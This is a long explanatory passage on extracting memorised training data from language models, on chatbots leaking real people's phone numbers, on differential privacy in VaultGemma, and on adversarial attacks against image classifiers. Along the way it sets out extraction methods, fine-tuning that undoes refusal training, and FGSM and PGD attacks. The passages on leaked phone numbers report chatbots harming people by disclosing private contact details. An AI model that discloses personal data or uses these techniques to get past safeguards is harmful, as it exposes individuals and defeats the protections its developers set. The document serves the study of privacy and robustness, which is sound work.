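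Researchers used OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, to measure how often the standard extraction test mistakes predictable text for memorized text. They tested 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries in the training set and 5,000 from entries dated after the training cutoff, giving the model 50 tokens of each passage as a prompt. The model completed the next 10 tokens correctly for 7.54% of the training passages. The estimated false alarm rate, based on the unseen passages, was 1.84%, so predictability could explain about 24% of the apparent extractions. When the model had to complete 50 tokens, the match rate for training passages fell to 0.74% and the estimated false alarm rate to 0.04%. Even that 0.04% was too high, because the one supposedly unseen passage that matched was later found in the training data.

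The same comparison works for a single passage. Score the passage by the probability p that the model produces it, and do the same for N similar passages the model never saw. The chance of a false alarm is then at most

(1 + number of unseen passages that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

If four of 5,000 unseen passages score as high as the candidate, this is 5 / 5,001, or 0.1%. The result holds only if the unseen passages are comparable to the candidate and truly unseen, which is hard to ensure. To test *The Hunger Games*, the researchers used a later novel in the same series as the comparison and had to remove that novel's quotations from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven".

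Such comparisons can also reveal memorisation that nobody could exploit. Llama 3.1 70B gave 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* a higher probability than anything in the comparison book, but those probabilities could still be tiny. An attacker would need about 3 × 10²¹ tries for a 95% chance of seeing a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ at least once. At a thousand tries a second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. With a limit of 100,000 tries per passage, an attacker could expect to extract 12.3% of the book exactly, or 18.7% allowing for small errors. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues propose using "extractable memorization" only for text that stands out from unseen text and that someone could realistically extract.

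Their argument weakens many claims based on short matches, but it barely affects the January results. Ahmed and colleagues counted only matches of at least 100 words, and the false alarms on Wikipedia had almost vanished at about 38 words. The study's control was loose because it was one novel by a different author and never reached phase 2. But predictability can't plausibly explain the extraction of 9,070 nearly exact words of *Harry Potter*.

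By contrast, some researchers argue from similar evidence that extracting a passage does not reliably prove it was in the training data, because models can complete passages word for word without having trained on that exact text. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues reply that the training data often contained near-copies of these passages, so the model had in effect seen them.

No published study appears to have tested extraction on a commercial model released in 2026. The closest work is a side check in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of writing style in which several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol, wrote research papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones. The check looked for runs of 8 and 13 words that the GPT models' papers shared with the body of the originals, with unrelated papers as a baseline for chance overlap. The overlap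 was slightly higher for the older GPT-4o, probably because it had nearly copied the abstract. The study did not try to make the models reproduce the originals, so the check reveals little about what an attacker could extract.

### Phone numbers in chatbot answers

Much of the private information in training data is short, which makes it harder to identify than a novel. In May 2026, Eileen Guo reported in MIT Technology Review that chatbots were giving out people's real phone numbers. The University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab wrote in *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People's Real Phone Numbers* (2026) that her article covered ongoing research by Yael Eiger, Meira Gilbert and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva.

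The Spanish outlet OKDiario retells two of the cases in *Fallo de seguridad inaudito de ChatGPT y Gemini*. In the first, Gilbert was testing Gemini and obtained Eiger's personal mobile number along with details of her research. In the second, Daniel Abraham, a software engineer in Israel, received a WhatsApp message from a stranger who wanted help with the payment app PayBox. Gemini had given the stranger Abraham's number as PayBox's customer service number, but Abraham had never worked there, and the company offered no support on WhatsApp.

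A chatbot that gives out a real phone number may have memorised it, found it through a live web search, or made up a number that happens to belong to someone. We can rule out coincidence in Eiger's case because the number matched the name, but not in Abraham's, because an invented number in the right format may well be in use. Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* describes a Spanish engineer who in three months received at least eight calls or messages meant for pharmacies and other businesses. Both Gemini and ChatGPT had given out his number. Two models are unlikely to invent the same number, so they probably had a common source, such as a web page with an error.

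These reports do not show whether the models had memorised the numbers. The Romanian outlet A1.ro, in *ChatGPT poate să îți dezvăluie adresa și numărul de telefon*, notes that nobody outside the companies knows how particular numbers come up in answers, and the companies have not explained it. It adds that people who looked up their own numbers often found them on a single site, such as an employer's or a university's. A live search would find such a page easily, but a model could also have memorised it. Language models can memorise contact details, since the text extracted from GPT-2 in 2021 included names, phone numbers and email addresses.

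A tester could narrow down the number's source by repeating the question with web search switched off. If the correct number still appears beside the right name, the model has probably memorised it. If it appears only with search on, it more likely came from the search. The source matters to the person affected because taking down the page should eventually remove the number from search results, but it doesn't change the weights of a model that has already trained on it.

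In informal tests, chatbots differed in what they would reveal. ChatGPT gave a Gizmodo reporter an old address and an old phone number (*ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number*, 2026). *AI Chatbots Can Leak Your Personal Contact Including Phone Numbers, Sensitive Data* (2026), from Tech Times, traces what seems to be the same result to an old government document, although it credits the test to MIT Technology Review. Tech Times also reports that Grok, Claude and Perplexity refused similar requests, while Gemini withheld private numbers but found contact details that a journalist had made public.

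The scale of the problem is unclear. DeleteMe, a company that removes personal information from the web for a fee, told MIT Technology Review that customer queries about generative AI had risen by 400% in seven months. That is weak evidence, because the company benefits when people worry about their privacy and a query isn't a confirmed leak.

### What the defences leave open

Developers can act before training by removing duplicates and personal data, or afterwards by training the model to refuse and by filtering its output.

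**Deduplication** removes repeated text from the training data. This should reduce extraction, since repetition makes memorisation more likely. But one copy of each text remains, and A1.ro reports recent research suggesting that models can memorise text that appears infrequently. A filter for exact duplicates also misses copies with small changes in wording or formatting. Even a thorough filter for whole documents leaves quotations in place, so a developer could delete every spare copy of "The Raven" and still train on dozens of novels and essays that quote it.

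**Removing personal data** from the training set prevents a model from memorising the details that the developer finds. According to OKDiario, OpenAI says it filters its training data to reduce personal information. The task is huge, and personal data come in many forms. DataComp CommonPool, an open dataset for training image generators, contained copies of CVs, driving licences and bank cards. Filtering out personal data also doesn't remove copyrighted text or stop a chatbot from finding numbers by live search.

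Personal details have to be removed before training, because a model trained on them can recover them when prompted with a censored copy of the document. Wang and Asokan studied an attacker who obtains such a copy, for example after a court orders the training data released with personal details blacked out. They trained diffusion language models on 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron, then gave the models emails with the addresses and phone numbers hidden. The models filled in 2.5 to 4.5 times as many of the details as they did when given only the text preceding each detail. LLaDA-8B recovered 40.5% of the email addresses. The models had trained on each email five times, so the rates may be lower for data that a model sees once.

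**Refusal training** teaches a model to decline requests for such material, but leaves the memorised text in the weights. GPT-4.1 sometimes refused a request from Ahmed and colleagues and later complied with an identical one. Further training can also undo the refusals. Liu and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, trained GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full text, as a company might do to build a writing assistant. The models then reproduced up to 85–90% of the text of copyrighted books that were not in this extra training, including exact passages of more than 460 words. Training only on novels by Haruki Murakami made them reproduce books by more than 30 unrelated authors. Training on artificial text had far less effect.

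Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues list "Liu et al., 2026", probably this study, among those that risk overstating extraction by relying on short matches or on prompts that reveal too much. If so, the criticism applies more to the totals than to the longest passages, since a model is very unlikely to reproduce 460 words exactly just by working from a plot summary and imitating the style.

**Output filters** check a reply before the user sees it, so they can catch a phone number whether it comes from the weights or from a web search. But they can't distinguish a shop's number from a private person's by the digits alone. For books, developers have to choose how closely a passage must match before the filter blocks it. A filter that blocks only exact copies will let through a passage with a single changed word, so Ippolito and colleagues warned in 2022 that preventing exact copying "gives a false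 sense of privacy".

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues measured how much the chance of extracting a passage rises when near-copies count as well as exact copies. For the *Gatsby* passage, the exact text had a 14.3% chance of appearing, and the chance of getting either that text or one of two near-copies was 35.8%. In a sample of Wikipedia passages, 1.42% each had at least a one in a thousand chance of being reproduced exactly by OLMo 2 32B. Counting near-copies raised that share to 2.57%. For some passages, the chance of an exact copy was zero but the chance of a near-copy was over 85%. A filter with looser matching would catch more near-copies, but would also block more legitimate quotation.

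Filters and refusals no longer protect training data once a developer publishes the model's weights, because anyone can then run the model without the filter and train away the refusals. Only measures taken before or during training still protect the data, such as training with differential privacy, which Google used for its VaultGemma model.

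## VaultGemma: training a language model with differential privacy

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model with about one billion weights that anyone can download. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) describe it in the technical report *VaultGemma* as the largest open-weight language model trained with differential privacy from the start.

### Private gradient descent

The method dates from 2016. It limits the effect of each training example and then adds noise. VaultGemma's examples were sequences of 1,024 tokens, and each training step went as follows:

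1. Choose a batch at random, giving every sequence the same small chance of selection.
2. Calculate a separate gradient for each sequence in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient. If its length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is more than a limit C, shrink the whole gradient until its length is C.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add random noise to every entry of the sum. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σC, where σ is called the noise multiplier.
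5. Divide by the batch size B and adjust the weights by a small step in the opposite direction.
6. Add the privacy cost of the step to the total for the run.

In symbols, the gradient used for the update is

g = (1/B) · [Σ gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise]

In the hospital's readmission classifier, the patient with one admission and two conditions had a gradient of (−0.25, −0.50, −0.25), with length 0.61, if they returned. If they did not return, the gradient was (0.75, 1.50, 0.75), three times as long, because the model had given that outcome a low probability. Clipping with C = 0.5 shortens these to (−0.20, −0.41, −0.20) and (0.20, 0.41, 0.20), so the unexpected outcome no longer has more influence. Unusual records tend to have long gradients, and a model can fit them only by memorising them.

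After clipping, one sequence can change the sum by at most C. VaultGemma's noise multiplier was 0.614, so the noise in each entry was typically about 60% of C. This noise would hide little if an attacker knew which steps had used the sequence, so much of the protection comes from selecting sequences at random. The training data held 13 trillion tokens, or roughly 12.7 billion sequences, and a batch held about 518,000 sequences. Each sequence therefore had about a 1 in 24,500 chance of joining any given batch, and took part in about four of the 100,000 steps.

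The last stage, privacy accounting, converts all this into one ε and δ for the run. Google's software works out how likely each possible amount of leakage is in a single training step, then combines these probabilities over all the steps. Adding up a separate ε for every step would greatly overstate the total. The result for VaultGemma was ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

### Why large batches help

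Training adds noise to the sum of the gradients once per step, however many gradients the sum contains. In the hospital example, a noise multiplier of 0.614 gives noise of about 0.31 per entry. That is as large as the clipped gradient when the batch has one patient, but averaging over 100 patients reduces the noise to 0.003 and preserves whatever their gradients have in common.

A larger batch also uses each sequence more often, so the developer must raise σ to keep the same ε. At noise levels like VaultGemma's, doubling the batch requires much less than double the noise, so the average still becomes more accurate. In a blog post also titled *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) call the key quantity the noise-batch ratio. They found that private training works best with a much smaller model and much larger batches than a developer would otherwise choose. They also found that relaxing ε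 brings diminishing returns unless the developer also adds computing power or data.

This means private training takes a lot of computation. Google trained VaultGemma on 2,048 of its chips, using batches of about 530 million tokens. Training processed 53 trillion tokens in all, or about four passes through the dataset. To make such large batches feasible, Google shortened the sequences to 1,024 tokens, which is also the most text the finished model can take in at once.

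### What ε = 2 means

Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 1% chance that a certain sequence was in the training data, or odds of 1 to 99. If we ignore δ, examining the model can multiply those odds by at most e^ε. For ε = 2 that factor is 7.39, so the odds rise to at most 7.39 to 99, a probability of 6.9%. An attacker who started at 50% could reach at most 88%.

The same factor gives much stronger protection against extraction. Suppose a phone number appears in one sequence, and a model trained without that sequence would have a one in a billion chance of writing the number after the owner's name. Training on the sequence can raise that chance to at most about seven in a billion. The table gives both limits for several values of ε, again ignoring δ.

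| ε | A 1% suspicion of membership can rise to | A one in a billion chance of writing the number can rise to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 2.7 in a billion |
| 2 | 6.9% | 7.4 in a billion |
| 8 | 96.8% | 3 in a million |
| 16 | Over 99.99% | 0.9% |

δ should be far below one divided by the number of records, but VaultGemma's published δ is slightly above that fraction, which is 0.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ for 12.7 billion sequences. However, private gradient descent is one of the common methods that do not fail catastrophically, and Google could have stated a smaller δ for the same run with a somewhat larger ε.

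### What one sequence leaves out

These limits apply to a single sequence. Google's software split long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together. It also sampled some documents up to seven times, though it sampled most of them fewer than three times. Each copy counts as a separate sequence under the guarantee.

If the same information appears in k sequences, the attacker's odds can grow by a factor of up to e^(kε). With two sequences, the 1% suspicion can rise to 36%, and with three, to 80%. The phone number starts from much longer odds, but if it appears in ten sequences, its limit is nearly 50%. These are upper limits, and the real leakage may be far lower. Still, the guarantee gives little protection to a number that someone put at the bottom of ten forum posts, or that several directories copied from one another.

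Sinha and McKenna write that VaultGemma "essentially does not know" a fact found in only one sequence, but they acknowledge that it can generally supply a fact that many sequences contain. A useful model has to learn common facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France. But it can learn a widely copied secret in the same way, because private gradient descent cannot distinguish the secret from common knowledge.

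A developer could instead protect everything one person contributed, which is called user-level privacy. Sinha and McKenna recommend this where the developer can tell which data belong to which user. A phone keyboard company can do that, but it is much harder with text from the open web. Even where this is possible, user-level privacy would not cover what others wrote about a person.

### The memorisation test and the loss of ability

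Google also ran the usual 50-token extraction test on about a million training passages, counting a continuation as approximately memorised if it was within 10% of the original. VaultGemma produced no exact or approximate matches, while every ordinary Gemma model in the comparison produced some. If the passages were a fair sample, the true rate for VaultGemma is probably below about three in a million. The test would miss passages that leak only occasionally, but the formal guarantee covers those too.

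Training with differential privacy made VaultGemma much less capable. The table shows percentage scores from the technical report for VaultGemma, for a Google model of similar size trained without differential privacy, and for the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |
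| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 68.00 | 77.37 | 70.51 |
| BoolQ (yes or no questions) | 62.04 | 68.75 | 61.80 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 26.45 | 38.31 | 39.78 |

Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private models from roughly five years earlier. This slightly overstates the results, since GPT-2 did better on three of these six tests and VaultGemma's ARC-Challenge score is close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

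The largest gap is on TriviaQA, which depends most on remembered facts. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, tested this independently. They gave each model a Wikipedia article's title and had it write the article. Another language model then split the generated text into claims and checked them against the real article. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, even though the articles dated from after its training.

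Neither comparison isolates the effect of privacy. Gemma 3 was trained with a newer recipe. Gemma 2 2B used the same data as VaultGemma and scored 50.3% on the science topics, but it is about twice as large as VaultGemma. The automatic checker also makes mistakes. Still, VaultGemma scored lower than all three ordinary Gemma models on all three sets of articles, so the direction of the result is fairly certain.

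Ramesh and colleagues also tested how often a fact has to recur before a private model learns it. They trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries, over 15 passes through the data. Without privacy, it learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, or 900 times in all, and at ε = 13 or below, 60 times per pass was not enough. These thresholds show how much repetition private training can require when the dataset is small. They don't carry over to a run with far more data and larger batches, since VaultGemma learned many facts at ε = 2.

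The private models also sometimes gave wrong details instead of leaving out what they had failed to learn. In tests on GPT-J, an older model with six billion weights, private training spread the probability of the next token over more candidates. Ramesh and colleagues suggest that this makes the model more likely to produce a wrong name or date.

### Training after the guarantee

Google released VaultGemma without the further training that turns a language model into a chatbot. Anyone who wants a working product has to do that training themselves, and Google's model card, *vaultgemma 1b*, suggests fine-tuning the model (training it further on a smaller dataset) on sensitive data from healthcare or finance.

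Such training does not weaken the protection of the original sequences, provided it doesn't use them again. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the general rule, called post-processing, that a guarantee about private data still holds after any calculation that doesn't use those data again. But the original guarantee does not cover new data. If a hospital fine-tunes VaultGemma on discharge letters in the ordinary way, the model may reproduce those letters. To protect them, the hospital would need to use private gradient descent again, with its own ε and a privacy unit that fits its records, such as everything about one patient.

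Fine-tuning an ordinary model with differential privacy takes less compute than pretraining with it, but protects only the fine-tuning data. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues warn that calling such a model "private" can create a false sense of security, because the model may still reproduce text from its original training data.

Even so, most of the recent work on larger models takes this route. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), a paper on the software behind VaultGemma, reports that Google has privately fine-tuned models with several billion weights for internal use. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, McKenna and colleagues, June 2026) presents a method for companies to do the same with Gemma models. As of October 2026, no language model larger than VaultGemma appears to have been released with fully private pre-training.

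### The case for a looser ε

Many developers accept a larger ε than VaultGemma's, often around 8, because it requires less noise, which makes the model more accurate. They mainly argue that known attacks achieve far less than the formula allows. In *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Pythia 1B, a small open model, on six datasets, then ran membership inference attacks. They scored each attack by how often it ranked a training record above one from outside the training set, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1.

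Without differential privacy, the strongest attack scored an average of 0.98 on text unlike the model's original training data and 1.00 on text like it. At ε = 8, these averages fell to 0.73 and 0.78, although the formula would allow an almost perfect score. A simpler attack, which compares the model's loss with that of a reference model, fell to 0.51 and 0.55.

However, such results describe only the attacks that someone has tried. A developer who had run only the simpler attack would have concluded that almost nothing leaked. Differential privacy was attractive because it covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, but at ε = 8 the guarantee allows a 1% suspicion of membership to become near certainty. The measurements are also imperfect. At ε = 0.1 the strongest attack averaged above 0.6, although the guarantee allows only about 0.52, so something other than leakage probably raised its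 scores and may have done so at ε = 8 as well.

The protection that a looser ε guarantees therefore depends on the harm. ε = 8 guarantees almost no protection when membership in the training data is enough to reveal a diagnosis. If the harm is a model reciting a phone number found in a single sequence, ε = 8 still limits the chance to about three in a million per attempt.

A looser ε also doesn't always preserve much accuracy. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including some on AI products that did not exist when the model was first trained. Fine-tuning without differential privacy raised the share of correct claims about AI topics from 32.9% to 37.7%. With differential privacy, the share was 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8, the latter no better than before fine-tuning.

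## Image classifiers under small, deliberate changes to the input

A model that leaks none of its training data can still give a wrong answer when someone alters its input. Researchers have studied this weakness most in image classifiers, and a public leaderboard, RobustBench, ranks classifiers by how well they resist it. Its main tests use two collections of labelled photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as "ship" and "frog", while ImageNet has larger images in 1,000 classes.

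A computer stores each pixel as three numbers from 0 to 255, one each for red, green and blue. In the main CIFAR-10 test, the attacker may raise or lower each number by up to 8, or 8/255 of the full range. The limit for ImageNet is 4/255. People can hardly see such changes. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, lists an undefended network that classifies 94.78% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. When an attacker alters the images within the limit, the network classifies none of them correctly.

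### Gradient attacks

An attacker with white-box access can calculate how the loss changes with each input number, then move every number by the full allowance in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here x is the image, y is its true label, L is the loss, and the sign is +1 or −1 for each number. The limit ε is 8/255 and is unrelated to the privacy budget, which is also written ε. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced this one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2015).

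A linear example shows why it works. Take a classifier like the hospital's, but with 3,072 inputs (32 × 32 pixels × 3 colours) on a scale from 0 to 1, and let every weight be 0.01 or −0.01. The attacker lowers each input that has a positive weight and raises the others, all by 8/255. Each change lowers the score z by only about 0.0003, but together they lower it by

3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96

If z started at 0.5, the probability falls from 62% to 39% and the answer flips. If the attacker had chosen the directions at random, most of the changes would have cancelled out, and z would typically have moved by about 0.017. The hospital's classifier has much larger weights, 0.5 and 0.8, but only two inputs, so changes of 8/255 would move its score by 0.04.

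The loss of a neural network curves, so the best direction at the original image may be wrong a little further away. The iterated attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), therefore takes smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

The clip function moves any number beyond the limit back to the nearest permitted value. With a step size α of 2/255, ten steps could move each number a total of 20/255, which gives the attack room to change direction within a limit of 8/255. Attackers often run PGD several times from random starting points and keep the best result.

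### Two explanations

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to local linearity. Designers build networks largely from linear pieces because these are easy to train, so over short distances a network behaves much like the classifier above. If so, a single step will often be enough to fool a network, random noise of the same size will do far less harm, and a change made for one network will often fool another that has learned similar weights. All three predictions hold in many cases. But a network trained against the one-step attack can resist it and still fail under PGD, so its loss can't be close to linear over the whole permitted range. Local linearity also doesn't explain why a network relies on patterns that people can't see.

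*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) offers an explanation for these failures. Training leads a network to use any pattern that helps predict the label, whether or not people notice it. The paper calls some of these patterns, such as the shape of an ear, robust features because they still indicate the right class after a small attack. Non-robust features, which might be faint textures, also predict the label in ordinary photographs, but a small change to the image can make them indicate the wrong class. On this account, an adversarial example contains real evidence for the wrong class, but only the network uses that evidence.

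The account makes a surprising prediction, that a network could learn to recognise ordinary photographs from adversarial examples with wrong labels. Ilyas and colleagues tested it as follows:

1. Choose a random class for each CIFAR-10 training image.
2. Alter the image slightly until a standard network assigns it to that class.
3. Label the altered image with the chosen class, so that a picture of a dog might now carry the label "cat".
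4. Train a new network on these images and test it on ordinary ones.

About nine in ten of the labels would look wrong to a person. Yet the new network classified 63% of the ordinary test images correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. It could have learned to do this only from the small changes, because nothing else in the images matched the labels.

In a published reply the same year, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network learned almost nothing about ordinary images. Some attacks therefore exploit useful patterns, while others exploit quirks of one network. The two explanations are compatible, since local linearity explains how small changes add up and the features account explains why the weights respond to them. But only the features account predicts that a robust network will be less accurate on ordinary images, because the network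 has to give up patterns that help classify them.

### Adversarial training

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, give the usual formula for adversarial training, in which θ stands for the weights and δ for the change to the image:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

The attacker's problem, the inner maximum, is to find the permitted change that raises the loss most, and the developer's problem, the outer minimum, is to find weights that keep this worst-case loss low. For each batch of images, the developer runs PGD against the current weights, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images with their correct labels. With a ten-step attack, each update takes about eleven gradient calculations instead of one.

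Madry and colleagues made adversarial training, which trains a network on deliberately altered images, the standard defense in a 2018 paper. Their network correctly classified 87.14% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 44.04% under attack.

PGD only approximates the inner maximum, so a developer can't be sure that a stronger attack wouldn't succeed. Adversarially trained networks also overfit badly, so they resist attacks on training images better than attacks on new ones. Protection also weakens as the limit on the size of the change increases. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a small network trained with ten-step PGD had a robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 47% at a limit of 8/255, 22% at 16/255 and 11%, barely better than guessing, at 32/255.

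### Defences that hid the gradient

Adversarial training is slow, so researchers looked for faster defences, but many that they published made the gradient useless to an attacker without making the network more robust. For example, a defence might round every colour value to the nearest multiple of 17 before the network classifies the image. Values of 100 and 101 both become 102, so a tiny change has no effect and the gradient is zero. PGD then has no direction to follow and fails. The network is still vulnerable, because an attacker can lower the value from 100 to 92, which rounds to 85 instead of 102, so a permitted change of 8 becomes a change of 17.

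Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a single 2018 conference in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Seven relied on hidden gradients, and the researchers broke six of these completely and one partly. Where a defence used a step such as rounding, they calculated the gradient as if that step passed its input through unchanged. Where a defence altered the image at random, for instance by resizing it, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. They also listed warning signs of a hidden gradient. The gradient is probably misleading if a one-step attack beats PGD, if a black-box attack beats a white-box one, or if robust accuracy stays above zero when the attacker may change the image without limit.

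AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, made it easier to catch overestimates of a defence's robustness. It runs four attacks with fixed settings, so the result doesn't depend on how hard the defence's designers tried to break it. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step sizes automatically and use different losses. The third searches for the smallest change to the image that alters the classifier's answer. The fourth changes random square patches and keeps the changes that push the classifier towards a mistake. It uses no gradients, so a defence can't stop it by hiding them. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the classifier gets it right under all four attacks.

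According to Talluri's *AUTO-ART* (2026), Croce and Hein retested more than 50 defended models and found robust accuracy lower than the published figure in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points. In late 2020, the RobustBench leaderboard, *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, listed four published defences with robust accuracy below 2%. AutoAttack remains the usual test, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) calls it the standard tool of the field's reference benchmark.

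AutoAttack is a fixed test, so developers can design defences that happen to resist its four attacks but not others. Adaptive attacks avoid this problem because they are designed around how each defence works. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues used them to break thirteen recent defences, most of which the designers had already tested with adaptive attacks. Croce and colleagues therefore accept results from adaptive attacks alongside AutoAttack and list the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found for each model. They generally exclude models that have mostly zero gradients, behave randomly or run an optimisation while classifying, because these designs often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust.

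The rule about the lowest figure changes which network ranks first on CIFAR-10. MeanSparse is an add-on that suppresses small variations inside a network that has already had adversarial training. A MeanSparse network has the best result under AutoAttack alone, at 75.28%, but Croce and colleagues list it at 73.10%, below the 73.71% of a network with the same architecture and no add-on. The other five MeanSparse networks in their tables also rank just below the networks they appear to modify. The lower figures probably come from a stronger attack, in which case the add-on made the networks harder for AutoAttack to fool but no more robust.

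Researchers still make the mistakes of 2018 when they test defences. A more recent family of defences, diffusion purification, adds noise to an image and then uses an image generator to remove it, in the hope of removing the attack as well. According to Talluri, Kassis and colleagues found in 2025 that earlier tests of these defences had calculated the gradients wrongly and tried too few random draws. When they corrected both errors, the defences' robustness collapsed. Defences for language-model assistants and for a superhuman Go program have also failed under adaptive attacks.

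### A guarantee from random noise

Randomised smoothing replaces the contest between attacks and defences with a proof. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter classify many copies of an image, each with different random noise, and return the most common answer. The noise on each number follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the most common class has probability p₁ and the runner-up has p₂, no change shorter than R can alter the answer, where

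R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1,

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64

The proof works because a small change to the image moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds overlap. After a change of length r, the leading class's probability is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − r/σ), whatever network does the classifying. For r = 0.3 in the example, that is at least 75%. The guarantee ends at r = 0.64, where the leading class could fall to 50% and tie with the runner-up.

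The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number, with colour values on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who spread a change of length 0.64 evenly over a CIFAR-10 image could alter each of its 3,072 numbers by only about 3/255. Covering every change allowed in the main RobustBench test would require a radius of 1.74. With σ = 0.5, the leading class would then have to win about 99.97% of the noisy copies. For the same probabilities, more noise gives a larger radius, but it also makes the copies harder to classify.

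Nobody can calculate p₁, the probability that the network gives its most likely answer on a noisy copy of the image, exactly for a large network. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter therefore estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies per image and allowed a 0.1% chance of error. On ImageNet, they certified correct answers for 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5. A better attack can't lower this figure, but the guarantee doesn't cover larger changes.

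### The best results and their cost

The table gives results under the main RobustBench limits.

| Test | Model | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (8/255) | Undefended network | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10 (8/255) | Madry and colleagues, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10 (8/255) | Best in late 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| CIFAR-10 (8/255) | Best listed since | 93.68% | 73.71% |
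| ImageNet (4/255) | Undefended ResNet-50 | 76.52% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet (4/255) | Best listed | 78.62% | 59.68% |

Progress on CIFAR-10 has slowed. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). The network at 73.71% comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). The researchers measured how robust accuracy grows with network size and with the amount and quality of training data. They predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, and that getting far beyond their own result by scale alone is impractical. In a small test with people, they estimated that human accuracy on the attacked images also levels off near 90%, because some of the altered images no longer fit their original labels. Part of the gap below 100% is therefore due to a flaw in the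 test, but every network so far is still far below 90%.

The undefended model in the ImageNet rows, ResNet-50, is an older and smaller design than the robust model, so the robust model's higher accuracy on unaltered images doesn't show that a model can be made robust without losing accuracy. Bunzel compared all 186 adversarially trained models in four RobustBench tests against better baselines. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy on unaltered images the robust models lost on average.

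| Test | Against the best ordinary model | Against the same or a similar architecture | Exact architecture matches only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (8/255) | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-100 (8/255) | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet (4/255) | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The first column overstates how much adversarial training lowers accuracy, because it also reflects differences in architecture and data. The best ordinary ImageNet model, CoCa, scored 91.0% after learning from billions of images outside ImageNet. The third column gives the fairest comparison, but its ImageNet baselines come from an older training recipe, so the true drop there may be larger.

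The leading robust models lose less accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images than the average robust model, but the loss still matters in use. The best ordinary model misclassifies one in 200 unaltered images, while the MeanSparse network that leads under AutoAttack misclassifies about 13 in 200. A developer can recover some of this accuracy by combining a robust classifier with an ordinary one. MixedNUTS does this and reaches 95.19% accuracy on unaltered images while keeping 69.71% robust accuracy.

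These losses fit the features account, which predicts that a robust network must ignore useful patterns. But they don't prove it, because adversarial training is also a harder task that needs larger networks and more data. The robust models added to the leaderboard in 2018 averaged 87% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, and those added in 2023 averaged 93%, so at least some of the early loss was avoidable.

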